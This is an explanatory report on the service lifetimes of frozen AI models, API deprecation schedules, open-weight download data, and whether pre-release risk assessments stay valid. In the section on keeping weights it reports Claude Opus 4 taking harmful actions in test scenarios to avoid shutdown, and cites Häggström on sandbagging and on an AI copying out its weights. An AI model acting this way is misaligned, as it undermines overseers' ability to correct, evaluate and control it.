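# How long unchanged AI models stay in use, and whether their risk assessments should be repeated

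## What is a frozen AI model, and what does a risk assessment of it claim?

A frozen AI model is one that its developer has stopped changing, so the numbers it uses to compute answers stay the same for as long as it is in use. One example is gpt-4-0613, made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced the model on 13 June 2023, and other firms' software could send requests to it over the network. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of withdrawals, later gave 23 October 2026 as the date access would end. On 27 October, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched the model off. It had been in service for three years and four months.

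Developers usually assess a model's risks before deciding whether to release it, by testing what it can do and how well its protections hold. Once released, the model stays in use while the tools, users, attackers and defences around it change. Whether the original assessment still holds depends on what it claimed and on what stays the same when a developer freezes a model.

### Weights, snapshots and names

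A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Once training ends, the developer can store the weights in a file and leave them unchanged. A snapshot is one such frozen version, with its own name that developers can use to request it. For example, the last four digits of gpt-4-0613 give its date, 13 June.

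A model's name can refer to different snapshots over time. In the spring of 2023, a program that requested "gpt-4" got the March snapshot, gpt-4-0314. On 27 June, OpenAI moved the name to gpt-4-0613, and every program that used it began to receive answers from different weights without any change to its code. OpenAI acknowledged that a newer version might do worse on some tasks, so it let customers "pin" a dated snapshot, promising that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-4*, lists "gpt-4" as an alias of the June snapshot. Test reports on "gpt-4" from April 2023 and from that autumn therefore concern two different models.

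The model behind some names changes often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots behind the name "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Similar names can also work differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Model IDs and versioning* that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a single fixed snapshot. Anyone who wants to know which model an old assessment covered has to find out which weights the name referred to on the day of the test.

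A model's behaviour can change slightly even when its weights stay fixed. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model ID but may update the software that serves the model, including the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for harmful content and the code that picks each next word. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, took in images, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI kept the models' names the same and did not state whether their weights had changed.

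These cases all concern API models. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, and an API model runs on the provider's computers. The provider can therefore change the systems around the model, monitor how people use it, and end access. OpenAI classifies its API models as active, deprecated (the company has announced a shutdown date but the model is still available) or shut down. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after it is shut down by buying dedicated capacity.

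An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer can take the file off its own website but cannot recall existing copies, see what people do with them or put a new filter in front of them. But outsiders can check that their copy is the same file that somebody tested two years ago, whereas API customers have to trust the provider on this.

### What an assessment contains

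A pre-release assessment has several parts, and they age differently.

Capability tests measure what the model can do. Testers give it tasks related to a serious harm, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and count how often it succeeds. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. They may rewrite the prompt, allow many attempts, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard.

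Safeguard tests measure how well protections hold. Some protections are inside the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse, and others are around it, such as filters and account checks. In one experiment, reported in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances and had a language model write many requests for instructions on making them. They then measured each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it would draw harmful content from the model under test. This probability is often small but not zero, even for requests that the model refuses nearly every time.

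The assessment also rests on assumptions about who will use the model and with what tools. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-4-0613 to call external tools, and in the June 2023 announcement it warned that text returned by a tool could instruct the model to do things the user never asked for. It left protection against this entirely to developers, telling them to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before their software sends an email or makes a purchase.

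Finally, somebody judges that the risk is acceptable, which no test can establish on its own. They base this judgement on the measured capability, the strength of the safeguards, the assumptions, and how much room remains before the model reaches a dangerous level (the safety margin).

### The case for trusting an old assessment

Given an input x and settings s, such as the rule for picking each next word, a model with weights θ gives every possible output y a probability P(y | x, s, θ). This probability does not depend on the date. If θ, x and s are the same in 2026 as in 2023, the distribution of outputs is the same too, and repeating a 2023 test would give the same result, apart from random variation in the sampled outputs. Statisticians call a process of this kind stationary. Physical things are different because they wear. A bearing that passed inspection in 2023 has three more years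 of wear by 2026, so people have good reason to distrust the old inspection.

A frozen model's distribution of answers to a prompt stays constant, but single answers can still differ. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment that drew 100 answers for each combination of prompt and settings. Failures still appeared at a rate of about 5.5% with the randomness setting at zero. Estimates of the failure rate based on one or a few answers per prompt were too low. A model that refuses a request on Monday and grants it on Thursday may therefore be unchanged, so a good test has to measure how often the model fails.

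In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study the chance that the next use of a system will bring a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. They prove that this chance never rises with more observations, and shrinks towards zero in the long run, if inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and the set of possible outputs is countable, as it is for text. On this view, three years of use without a new kind of failure are further evidence that one is unlikely. Replacing the model is the greater worry, because the replacement is a different function with failures of its own. Batista warned users leaving gpt-4-0613 that a substitute might not behave identically. Someone who accepts these premises should conclude that reassessing a frozen model every year wastes the testers' time.

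### What a clean test proves

The same reasoning lets testers put a number on their confidence. Suppose they run n independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, a clean run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want the largest p that a clean run does not make implausible, and by convention they draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

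p ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For 99% confidence, testers replace the 3 with about 4.6, which gives a bound of about 0.15%.

Drug researchers call the formula the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with zero cases of a side effect does not prove that the drug never causes it, and that much depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same caution applies equally to AI.

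An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate still allows many failures in deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of requests times the failure rate. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day, even if the test found none. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day in deployment. This weakness is present on the day of release, however, and gives no reason to think that the result becomes less accurate over time.

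Independence also matters. The stress-testing experiment drew 9,000 answers per model, but from only 90 prompts. If every answer had been clean, 3/9,000 would have bounded the average failure rate on those 90 prompts at about 0.03%. But the experiment would still have sampled only 90 of the prompts people might type. If those prompts were drawn at random from real traffic, up to 3/90 of that traffic, about 3.3%, could be prompts on which the model always fails.

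Testers can also invalidate the bound by restarting the test after a failure. Suppose a model fails in exactly 0.1% of trials, and after each failure its developer applies a patch that does nothing and restarts the count, until 3,000 trials in a row are clean. Each start has about a 5% chance of success, so within 14 starts the developer has a better than even chance of passing. Li and colleagues designed their method for developers who want to keep checking and stop when the number looks good. Their bound on new kinds of failure stays valid whenever the testing stops.

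### Where the bound stops

All of this holds only for inputs and conditions like those in the test. For example, a model might fail on 0.1% of requests of the kind that the testers used, and on 20% of requests of a kind that they never tried. If the untried kind makes up 1% of real requests, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%, which is three times the bound even though the weights haven't changed. The 3,000 trials included no requests of the untried kind, so they place no limit on its failure rate, which could as well have been 90%.

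Jones and colleagues can forecast, from a small evaluation, how bad the worst requests will be in a deployment up to a thousand times larger. They assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and they note that data from a trial with early users does not account for change over time. Li and colleagues extend their guarantee to cases where the tested tasks differ from the real ones in a known way, but a developer in June 2023 could not have known what people would ask of a model in 2026.

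The size of this error in practice remains poorly measured. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts based on earlier real traffic with how often GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, misbehaved once in use. Changes in what users typed mattered less than one might expect. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and the worst errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one. This is mildly good news for anyone relying on an old test, but the traffic came from GPT-5.2, a model less than a year older, and the result may not hold over a gap of three years.

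A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes, as one of its key claims, that the system's error rate will not drift past a set limit during deployment. It supports this claim by having the developer keep training the model while it is in use, so that the model adapts as its inputs change. A frozen model gets no such updates, so its safety case cannot support the claim this way. The paper also acknowledges that the argument fails where even a few errors can cause great harm, since continued training cannot be relied on there.

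A test result is a claim that, with particular weights, inputs, settings and tools, a model's failure rate was probably below some figure. If that was true in 2023, it is still true, because anyone who restored those conditions would find the same thing. Judging that a risk is acceptable also requires an estimate of expected harm, which is roughly N × p × h. Here N is the number of harmful attempts, p is the share of them in which the model gives real help, and h is the damage that follows from each success. Testers can measure p for the attempts they think of. N depends on how many people want to do harm and have access, and h depends on the defences they meet. These are facts about the world outside the model, as is the range of attempts people will actually make.

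Part of the protection for gpt-4-0613 was OpenAI's advice that developers use trusted tools and ask for confirmation. Running the 2023 tests again on the same weights could not have shown whether developers were still following that advice in October 2026.

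## How long do models offered through an API stay available?

Most API models are available for less time than gpt-4-0613, which OpenAI kept in service for 40 months. Excluding previews, most models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025 and have since withdrawn or scheduled for withdrawal last 12 to 21 months. In 2026 Google replaced one model after eight weeks. An assessment made at release therefore usually has to remain valid for more than a year, but nobody can know exactly how long in advance because providers change withdrawal dates.

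### From release to retirement

The simplest measure of a model's lifetime is the time from its release to its retirement, the day the provider's own API stops serving it. OpenAI, which calls that day the shutdown, publishes its dates in the list of withdrawals that covered gpt-4-0613. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations* are similar lists.

The date in an Anthropic model's name can be earlier than its release. Claude Opus 3's API name ends in 20240229, for 29 February 2024, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives its release as March 2024. Counting from the date in the name would add a few weeks at most to the time it was available.

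| Provider | Model | Released | Access ends | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| OpenAI | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | under 5 |
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
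| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | October 2026 | under 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | under 2 |

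The dates for Gemini 1.5 Pro come from Google Cloud, which rents computing to businesses. The other Google rows use dates from the Gemini API, a separate service for developers. GPT-4.5 was available so briefly because OpenAI offered it only as a preview, a label for models that customers should not build on. On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model and recommended GPT-4.1 instead.

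### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

Without the preview, the lifetimes of OpenAI's models in the table fall steadily, from 40 months to 29, 21 and 16. This is partly because the table includes only models with end dates. A list drawn up in late 2026 includes a model from August 2025 only if its provider has already decided to withdraw it. It leaves out longer-lived models that have no end date yet, so recent models would seem short-lived even if lifetimes had not changed.

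On Anthropic's list, the oldest Claude model still active is Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, so earlier models can be compared without leaving out any that are still in use. The six models released in 2024 lasted between 12 and 25 months, with an average of about 18. The five released from January to September 2025 lasted between 12 and 14 months, with an average of just under 13. Lifetimes at Anthropic did get shorter, but the numbers are small, and models released at the same time can differ as much as models from different years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3, Opus 3 and Haiku 3 in the same month, and they lasted about 17, 22 and 25 months.

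Retirements also come in batches. OpenAI scheduled about a dozen models for retirement on 23 October 2026. The oldest dated from June 2023 and the newest from April 2025, so their lifetimes ranged from 18 to 40 months. A model's lifetime at OpenAI therefore depends partly on when the company next retires a batch.

Google's models in the table show no consistent trend. Gemini 1.5 Pro was available for exactly one year, because Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* then typically set a retirement date at release. By May 2026, Google Cloud had changed the rule and announced the date only after the next stable version was out. Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 lasted longer than 1.5, but two of the 2026 Flash models (Google's faster, cheaper line) were replaced within months.

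Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a published end date may be unreliable. Google Cloud first listed 17 June 2026, a year after release, and in April moved the date to 16 October. On 3 August the date disappeared from the Gemini API's documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent tracker. On 18 September Google closed the 2.5 models to new users but promised to go on serving them "until further notice". On 2 November Google told customers that from 1 December it would send their requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to a copy of the notice in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Someone who planned to let the model's risk assessment lapse at retirement would have had four different answers in eight months about when that would be.

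### How much warning customers get

Anthropic promises at least 60 days between deprecation and retirement for publicly released models. It used to give more time, six months for Claude 2 and slightly longer for Claude Opus 3, but every retirement date it set in 2026 fell 60 to 62 days after the announcement.

For each active model, Anthropic also publishes a tentative date before which it does not expect to retire the model. This date is a year after release, so Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has a date of 9 November 2027. A model can stay active after its date, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did after 15 October 2026. Claude Mythos Preview has been deprecated since 9 June 2026 but has no retirement date.

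The minimum notice at OpenAI depends on the type of model:

- six months for generally available models
- three months for specialised variants, such as those adapted for coding
- as little as two weeks for previews.

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models with less notice if safety or compliance requires it. It gave customers six months' notice for gpt-4-0613 and GPT-5. But on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o, without explaining why models of that kind should get less.

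In March 2023 OpenAI gave customers only three days' notice before retiring four Codex models, which write computer code. It later relisted one of them, code-davinci-002, with an end date of January 2024. Models can also stay available well past the earliest retirement date announced. In June 2023 OpenAI said it would retire gpt-4-0314 no earlier than June 2024, and it kept the model until March 2026.

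Google's list of Gemini deprecations gives no minimum notice period. Google describes the listed dates as the earliest possible and promises to tell users the exact date in advance. Users of Gemini 2.0 Flash got more than three months' notice, and users of Gemini 2.5 Pro got 29 days. On 8 October 2026, Google announced the deprecation of Gemini 3.7 Flash and, in the same entry, told customers that their requests were already going to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

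Providers give notice before withdrawing a model so that customers can test a replacement and rewrite their software. A provider following its ordinary rules therefore leaves a model in use for two to six months after deciding to withdraw it.

### Use after retirement

A model can stay in use after its provider retires it from its own API, because other companies sell access to the same weights. Amazon Bedrock, for example, gives Amazon's cloud customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic notes that Bedrock and Google's equivalent service set their own retirement dates for Claude models. Microsoft's equivalent, Microsoft Foundry, follows Anthropic's dates.

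Availability differs in the same way between Google's own two services. The Gemini API began rerouting requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed both models on 16 November as available for a new half-price service.

Customers find this confusing. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, a user pointed out that the model had no shutdown date on one service but was due to retire on 20 October on the other. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, another customer, whose wellness app has to process its data in Canada, reported being told that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026. The replacements Google recommended did not appear to run in Canada, so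 this customer had a legal or contractual reason to keep the old model for as long as possible.

After a shutdown, OpenAI may keep a model running for one customer on reserved computers, called dedicated capacity, but it doesn't list which models it keeps running this way. The end date for gpt-4-0613 therefore marks only the end of general access, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone still uses the model.

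Customised copies can also outlast the original. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples, which produces a new set of weights. When OpenAI withdrew gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 in September 2024, it left customers' fine-tuned versions running. It scheduled the removal of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models for October 2026. Under its present rule, OpenAI removes fine-tuned versions when it removes their base model.

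At Anthropic, a request to a retired model fails with an error, so the customer finds out. When Google reroutes a model name, the customer's software keeps working under the old name but gets its answers from a newer model. Anyone who looks up the risk assessment published under that name will be reading about weights that the Gemini API no longer runs.

Providers also close models to new users while letting existing users continue. OpenAI did this with gpt-4-0314 in January 2024, and Google did it with Gemini 2.5 in September 2026. Closing a model this way reduces the number of people who could misuse it, although neither company gave that as its reason.

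### Why providers retire models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says that it retires models to make room for new releases, and that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with the number served. A model's weights have to be loaded into the memory of specialised chips before it can answer anyone, so ten lightly used models need ten sets of chips, even if one set could handle all the requests. Chips that serve an old model are not available for a new one. Google gave a similar reason when it closed Gemini 2.5 to new users.

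OpenAI has given other reasons for deprecating models. It described the models it deprecated in September 2025 as having "declining usage". It said it deprecated the batch that included gpt-4-0613 to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model.

None of the three companies' lists attributes a retirement to a new finding about risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their lists by saying that they retire older models as "safer and more capable" ones arrive, but that is a general remark, not a discovery about an old model. The lists are only weak evidence that such findings played no part, since companies seldom explain individual retirements and might prefer not to advertise a safety problem. The timing fits the stated reasons better, though, because a company that had just found a serious danger in one model would be unlikely to withdraw it six months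 later, on the same day as eleven others.

The model on the list most likely to be withdrawn quickly for safety reasons might be gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, which is for computer security work. OpenAI's rules allowed it to withdraw a preview with two weeks' notice, or less if safety required it, but on 5 November 2026 it gave 88 days' notice for this one. The withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT did involve a dispute about the model's effect on its users, but OpenAI gave no safety explanation for GPT-4o's API retirement dates.

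If providers retire models to free up capacity and reduce maintenance, retirement is a poor substitute for reassessment. It would depend on how much a model is used rather than how risky it is, so a risky model that many customers pay for may stay available. Short lifetimes do limit how outdated an assessment can become, but only as a side effect.

### Keeping the weights

Retiring a model usually doesn't delete its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It listed four drawbacks of retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers lose the chance to compare old models with new ones. Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when faced with replacement. In fictional scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for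 being kept in service, and when testers left it no acceptable way to do so, it took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Finally, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

Anthropic also committed to interviewing each model when it is deprecated. Staff ask the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models. They store the transcripts with the model's weights and a report on its deployment. Anthropic does not commit to acting on the answers. It tried the procedure on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a guide for those users, *Adapt to new model personas after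 deprecations*, which warns that Anthropic has historically deprecated most models about a year after release.

The deployment report is the part of these procedures closest to a second assessment of a model. Anthropic describes it as a counterpart to the tests before release. But it comes when the model is being retired, so it can inform decisions about later models and has little bearing on the one it describes.

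Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of claude.ai, its chat service, and to API customers who ask. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of the model, and because it was Anthropic's best-aligned model when released. In its interview, the model produced answers about wanting to go on sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays but do not edit them. Anthropic warns that a model's interview answers can depend on the context and on whether it takes the interview to be genuine. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

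Opus 3 is therefore a retired model that the public still uses. Others could return, since Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. A model brought back after several years would be used with newer tools and by different people, but Anthropic's commitments do not require a new risk assessment before a model is brought back.

The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström thinks the promise itself goes too far. In *On model weight preservation*, he accepts that users and researchers have good reasons to want old models kept, and that some caution about the welfare of AI systems is sensible. But he rejects the argument based on tests in which models resisted replacement. He thinks that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its own AI system, it should not have built that system.

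Häggström's main objection is that a model's dangers may be discovered only after release. He argues that tests before release can miss capabilities, partly because a capable model might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. He adds that since at least GPT-4 in 2023, people have kept finding new capabilities in models for months after release. If a company found that a model already in use was extremely good at designing biological weapons, it would need to be able to switch the model off quickly. If it also kept the weights, somebody could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic ought to break its promise to keep the weights in such a case, and he believes the case is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

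The strength of the objection depends on what deleting the weights would achieve. While a model is in service, its weights sit on many machines, possibly at several cloud companies. Withdrawing the model and keeping only one copy, on a computer with no network connection, would remove most of the opportunities for theft. Deleting that copy would remove the rest, but then no one could check whether the finding was right or study how the first tests missed the danger. A commenter on Häggström's essay suggested a compromise in which the weights are stored offline under maximum security, safety researchers study them for a limited period, and they are permanently deleted on a fixed date.

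That compromise would still break Anthropic's promise, which has no exception for dangerous models. Häggström is right on this point. Anthropic could answer him by adding an exception and saying who decides when it applies, without giving up anything it has promised for models like Opus 3.

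## How long do downloadable models stay in use?

Anthropic could delete a dangerous model because it controls who has the weights. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot delete or even retire the model, because people can keep running their copies for as long as they find them useful. Nobody can count all those copies. In 2025, Meta's models dropped out of the ten most used open-weight models on one large service within seven months. Yet more than half of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 date from 2022. The first figure covers use on one service and the second covers downloads, so neither shows how many people still run an old model.

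### Why there is no retirement date

Many developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, a site that held nearly 3 million public models by August 2026. Anyone who has a copy can upload it again. Meta required people to accept its terms and give contact details before downloading its Llama 3 models. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) describe discussions in which some users complained that Meta had turned them away and others pointed them to re-uploaded copies. Among the models with the most sustained discussion, they also list Miqu, which leaked from the French company Mistral and which an individual posted without a licence.

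People also make new models from old ones. They fine-tune them, or compress them by storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Almost all of this work happens outside the original developer's control. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the company's mid-year report, reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of them. A derivative has different weights from its original, so the original's risk assessment does not strictly cover it. It also gets a new name and date, although most of what it can do comes from the older model.

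Many people pay a company to run an open-weight model for them instead of downloading it. That company can withdraw the model, just as OpenAI withdrew gpt-4-0613, but its customers can then move to another host or run the model themselves. Because released weights can't be recalled, any safety margin has to last for as long as anyone uses the model.

### A half-life for use

A half-life is the time a quantity takes to fall by half. Physicists use it for radioactive decay, and it is also a simple way to describe a model that people gradually abandon. Suppose that use, measured in requests per month, halves every T months. After t months people are using the model at 2^(−t/T) of the original rate. Adding up all the use that is still to come at that point, and dividing it by the use over the model's whole life, gives the same figure:

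share of use still to come = 2^(−t/T).

With a half-life of six months, 2^(−12/6) = 1/4 of all use comes after the first year, and 2^(−24/6) = 1/16, or about 6%, comes after the second. The result depends heavily on T:

| Half-life | Use after year 1 | Use after year 2 | Use after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 6 months | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |
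| 24 months | 71% | 50% | 35% |

The formula assumes that all users are equally likely to give up the model, which is unrealistic. Suppose that 90% of a model's lifetime use comes from people who switch readily, with a half-life of six months, and 10% comes from products that contain the model, with a half-life of four years. About 13% of use would come after the second year, compared with 6% if everyone switched readily. More than 4% would come after the fifth year, compared with 0.1%, and nearly all of it would come from the products. At release, the products would account for less than 1.5% of use, so anyone estimating the half-life from the first few months would probably miss them.

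### What a download count measures

Most research on open-weight models relies on the download counts that Hugging Face publishes. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the site counts requests for particular files. These include requests for information about a file that don't download it, so a program that already has the model can add to the count by checking for a new version. The public counts also include automated requests and repeat requests from the same user.

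Download counts can include many repeats. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used internal records from Hugging Face, where several of its authors work. It counted at most one download per user per day, left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, and found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. By contrast, Hugging Face's public count for a single model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was 1.55 billion in seven months of 2026. This small model converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. Use of the site has grown, but most of the gap probably comes from programs that fetch the same file repeatedly.

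Longpre and colleagues attribute the many downloads of models from before 2023 to such programs. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022 that hardly anybody uses for anything else. These downloads make old models look more popular than they are.

Other errors make the counts too low. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company can download a model once, store it and serve it to any number of customers. Cloud providers also keep their own copies, and some users download from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. A company that downloaded a model in 2024 and has run it every day since may add nothing to the count for 2026. Counts can therefore overstate the use of old models that test software keeps fetching and understate the use of those that people installed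 once and kept.

Download estimates can vary greatly with the method used. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, using a public dashboard that does not remove repeat downloads by the same user. Lambert and Brand, who filtered out abnormal spikes in the data up to July 2025, counted 476 million downloads of all Llama models from November 2023 to March 2026.

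To limit the effect of automatic downloads, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads from a model's first year. They argue that better models have usually appeared by then and that automatic software makes most of the later requests. This method is reasonable for comparing developers' popularity, but it cannot show how long models stay in use because it excludes all downloads after the first year.

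The filter doesn't exclude old models that somebody has uploaded again. Among models that appeared on the site between August 2024 and August 2025, two of the ten most downloaded were copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Together they accounted for 3.5% of downloads, compared with 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded model. This is fairly good evidence that many people still wanted a model two or three years old, because the count includes only one download per user per day.

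### How quickly people move on

OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests to many different models, can measure tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Token counts are closer to actual use than downloads are, though the company supplies the data itself. Lambert and Brand analysed its figures for the ten most used open-weight models each month. Meta's share fell from 37.4% of tokens in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that none of its models was in the top ten. Newcomers can also rise quickly. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2%.

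Customers can switch models easily on OpenRouter, often by changing little more than the model's name in a request. People who have built their own systems around a model seem to move more slowly. Llama models had been downloaded 323.7 million times by September 2025, when they had already left OpenRouter's top ten, and 476.0 million times by March 2026. Llama and Google's Gemma were also each the basis for about a tenth of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, although neither Meta nor Google released many models in that time.

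Lambert and Brand argue that download figures and other evidence of use show the same trends. The trends match for the rise of Chinese models, which was their main subject, but not for the decline of Llama. Judging by OpenRouter's figures, use of Llama had almost ended, but judging by downloads, it was still growing. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because the company has a limited range of users and models, and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. OpenRouter's customers probably also include more people than usual who like to try the newest model, so its data may exaggerate how quickly everyone else moves on.

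Even on OpenRouter, some users stay with a model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered more than 100 trillion tokens of use across open and closed models combined. Some groups of early users kept using a model far longer than people who arrived later, which the two companies call the Cinderella "Glass Slipper" effect. This resembles the mixed curve above, in which a large group leaves quickly and a smaller one stays.

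Open-weight models remain common on OpenRouter, though their share of use has fallen. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that they handled 84.4% of tokens in the first week of 2024 and 48.4% in the week of 13 April 2026. Because they are cheap, they received only 15.3% of the spending in that April week, so their share of revenue understates their share of use about threefold.

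### Do real curves follow a half-life?

Lambert and Brand give cumulative downloads at fixed ages for several models, which allows a rough check of a six-month half-life. DeepSeek OCR, a Chinese model that reads text from images, had 4.3 million downloads in its first 30 days, 5.1 million in the next 30 and 3.4 million in the 30 after that. Over the following 90 days it averaged about 2.9 million a month. Its second 90 days brought 67% as many downloads as its first 90. A six-month half-life would give 71%, so the fit is close, although downloads rose in the second month before falling.

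Other popular models don't fit this pattern. Lambert and Brand calculate how many downloads a model needs to rank tenth among models of its size at a given age. For models with 1 to 5 billion parameters (another word for weights), this benchmark is 500,000 downloads after 30 days and 1.5 million after 60. DeepSeek OCR's scores against it imply about 3.4 million after 90 days and 9.3 million after 180. A popular small model therefore typically gets more downloads per month in months four to six than in its first month. This is partly because Lambert and Brand build the benchmark from the most downloaded models, which leaves out the failures, and partly because the whole site was growing fast. Total downloads for all the models they track rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later, so a model could gain downloads while losing market share.

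Models of a similar size can also age very differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was at about 19 times its benchmark after a week and 20 times after 180 days, while MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese company, fell from about four times its benchmark to below it within 90 days.

*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) instead counts the fine-tuned versions of each model. It uses a curve developed for citations of scientific papers, which usually rise, peak and then decline slowly. The curve fitted most models, with some outliers and abrupt jumps. It seems to describe adoption better than a half-life that begins on the day of release. But a count of new fine-tuned versions shows when people start using a model and gives little information about when they stop.

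Download counts don't measure how long people use a model. Someone who downloads a model today may run it for a week or for five years. If many people keep their copies, the number of users can keep rising for some time after monthly downloads start to fall.

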